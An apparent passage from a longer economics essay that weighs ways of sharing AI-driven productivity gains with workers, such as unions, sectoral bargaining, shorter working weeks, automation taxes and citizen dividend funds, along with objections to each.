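Between 1947 and 1973, American output per hour more than doubled, growing by about 3 per cent a year, and most people's pay rose quickly too. In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (2026), the economist Dean Baker argues that pay rose because institutions shared out the gains. He considers unions the most important of these, though they have since shrunk to just over 6 per cent of private-sector workers. The minimum wage also rose roughly in step with productivity until 1968, when unemployment was below 4 per cent.

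Baker blames the decline of American unions on laws that made it hard to organise, above all the Taft-Hartley Act. Unions have declined much less in Canada, which has a similar economy and culture, and this is a good reason to doubt that technology alone caused the American decline. But Congress passed Taft-Hartley in 1947, so the law was in force throughout the period that Baker admires. It may have weakened unions slowly, as more states used it to let workers avoid paying for the union that represented them.

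Other economists credit conditions that unions did not create. In a 1992 paper, Claudia Goldin and Robert Margo found that the gap between high and low wages had already narrowed sharply in the 1940s. They pointed to wartime wage controls and strong demand for less skilled workers, and thought the growing number of educated workers helped keep the gap narrow afterwards. Postwar economic growth was even faster in Europe than in the United States, partly because European countries were rebuilding and catching up with American methods.

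Catching up helps explain why the gains were large, but is a weaker explanation for why workers got so much of them. The evidence that unions helped is fairly strong. Henry Farber and colleagues (2021) used American opinion polls going back to 1936 and found that union households earned roughly 10 to 20 per cent more than similar non-union households. When union membership peaked at mid-century, members were also less educated than other workers, so the extra pay went to people who would otherwise have earned less. The researchers concluded that unions explain a significant share of the fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. Unions probably mattered a good deal, but rebuilding them now might not have the same effect, because the labour market has changed since the 1940s.

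### Proposals for sharing the gains from AI

Baker doubts that AI will cause a productivity boom, but if it does, he would cut the standard week to 36 hours, 32 or fewer, and require paid holidays. He points out that 150 million people working 40 hours a week work the same total hours as 300 million working 20. Workers would also want to know what would happen to their pay. If weekly pay stayed the same and output per hour grew everywhere at the average rate, that growth would take some years to cover the cost of a shorter week.

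| New standard week | Extra output per hour needed | Years at 3 per cent growth | Years at 2.3 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | 11% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 32 hours | 25% | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 20 hours | 100% | 23.4 | 30.5 |

The 3 per cent rate comes from the post-war boom, and 2.3 per cent is the American average since the end of 2019. Workers would get no pay rise after inflation in those years, because they would take the whole gain as shorter hours. In 2024, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to phase in a standard 32-hour week over four years without loss of pay. At these rates, firms would have had to cover about half of the cost in other ways.

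Baker also says that the minimum wage would be close to $28 an hour if it had kept pace with productivity, which is more than the typical American worker earns. Low unemployment in 1968 is poor evidence that a $28 minimum wouldn't reduce employment, because the minimum then was only about half the typical wage. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's simulation, even a $16 minimum reduced employment.

Several organisations want to strengthen unions. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups, argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers adopt AI. The series began with a proposal to strengthen unemployment insurance, which would help workers without a union contract. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*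 goes further and proposes that unions bargain with a whole industry at once, because a large membership is sometimes not enough.

In the claims office, for example, the clerks could not win much unless clerks at rival insurers won the same. An agreement that covers every insurer solves this, but customers then pay $12 a claim instead of $10.60.

A tax on automation could slow displacement or raise money for the people it harms. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a tax of $9.45 on each automated task stopped firms from automating too much. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculated that a tax on robots to reduce inequality should be only 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. At the higher rate, the tax on the claims office's software would be $37 a week, which would hardly affect the decision to buy it.

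A larger tax could protect the wrong tasks. Suppose a machine costs $17 an hour and can do either a dull task that pays a worker $18 an hour or a pleasant one that pays $40. A 10 per cent tax raises the machine's cost to $18.70, so the firm gives the dull task back to a person but still automates the pleasant one. Because many tedious jobs are badly paid, a flat tax would tend to discourage firms from automating tedious work before it discouraged them from eliminating good jobs.

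Public ownership would not affect which tasks firms automate. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed taxing large companies 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares to a fund that would pay every adult citizen. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments had not reduced overall employment but had raised the share of people in part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. So some people used the dividend to work less, which few employers would have allowed at full pay. But the dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, far too little to replace lost wages, and a fund that held AI shares would have lost value in autumn 2026.

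### Objections to protecting workers

Rules that protect tasks can preserve tedious work. Under a clause like the bookshop's, which bars AI from replacing human labour, staff may keep the stocktaking as well as the conversations about novels. A rule that protects people rather than tasks lets the employer automate the stocktaking and give staff other work. The best evidence that this is possible comes from Germany, where plants with works councils adopted robots as readily as other plants did. The writers' contract instead avoids the problem by leaving the choice to the writer.

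Protection can also slow the benefits to customers. Port operators told The Maritime Executive (2025), in *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*, that the lack of automation at the Port of New York and New Jersey was a handicap. They have a financial interest in saying so, and the consultancy McKinsey reported in 2018 that automated ports were 7 to 15 per cent less productive than conventional ones, though their operating costs were lower. *Dockworkers Ratify Labor Contract*, published by the manufacturers' lobby group NAM, puts the cost of the dispute's three-day strike at up to $2 billion.

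Higher prices matter more if protection becomes common. An extra dollar on an insurance claim makes little difference to anyone, but if every industry kept its savings for its own workers, those workers would lose much of their gain to higher prices on the things they buy. Pensioners and unemployed people would pay the higher prices without receiving any of the savings.

Competition limits what a single firm's workers can win, and the main contracts are consistent with this. The dockworkers' agreement covers about 35 ports from Maine to Texas, so a shipping line can't easily avoid them all. The writers bargain with the major studios together, but a film company can move production abroad more easily than a shipping line can avoid those ports. Seven booksellers have no power over the online shops that compete with their employer.

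The objection with the best evidence is that councils and unions may protect existing workers' jobs partly at the expense of people who never got one. German plants with councils hired significantly fewer new people around the time robots arrived, so total employment grew no faster than in other plants. Findeisen and colleagues found that councils also limited the pay gains of staff outside production. *Unions and Automation Risk*, which follows individual workplaces over time, found that automation can lead employers to hire more junior and unskilled production workers, but that unions cancel out this effect.

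This is a serious drawback when young people in jobs exposed to AI are already faring worse, and a ban on layoffs does nothing for them. A union can bargain for newcomers too. The Hollywood writers' 2023 contract set minimum numbers for writers' rooms, and the 2026 contract requires more kinds of series to employ two writers in addition to the head writer during production. But these rules create jobs only when studios order series.
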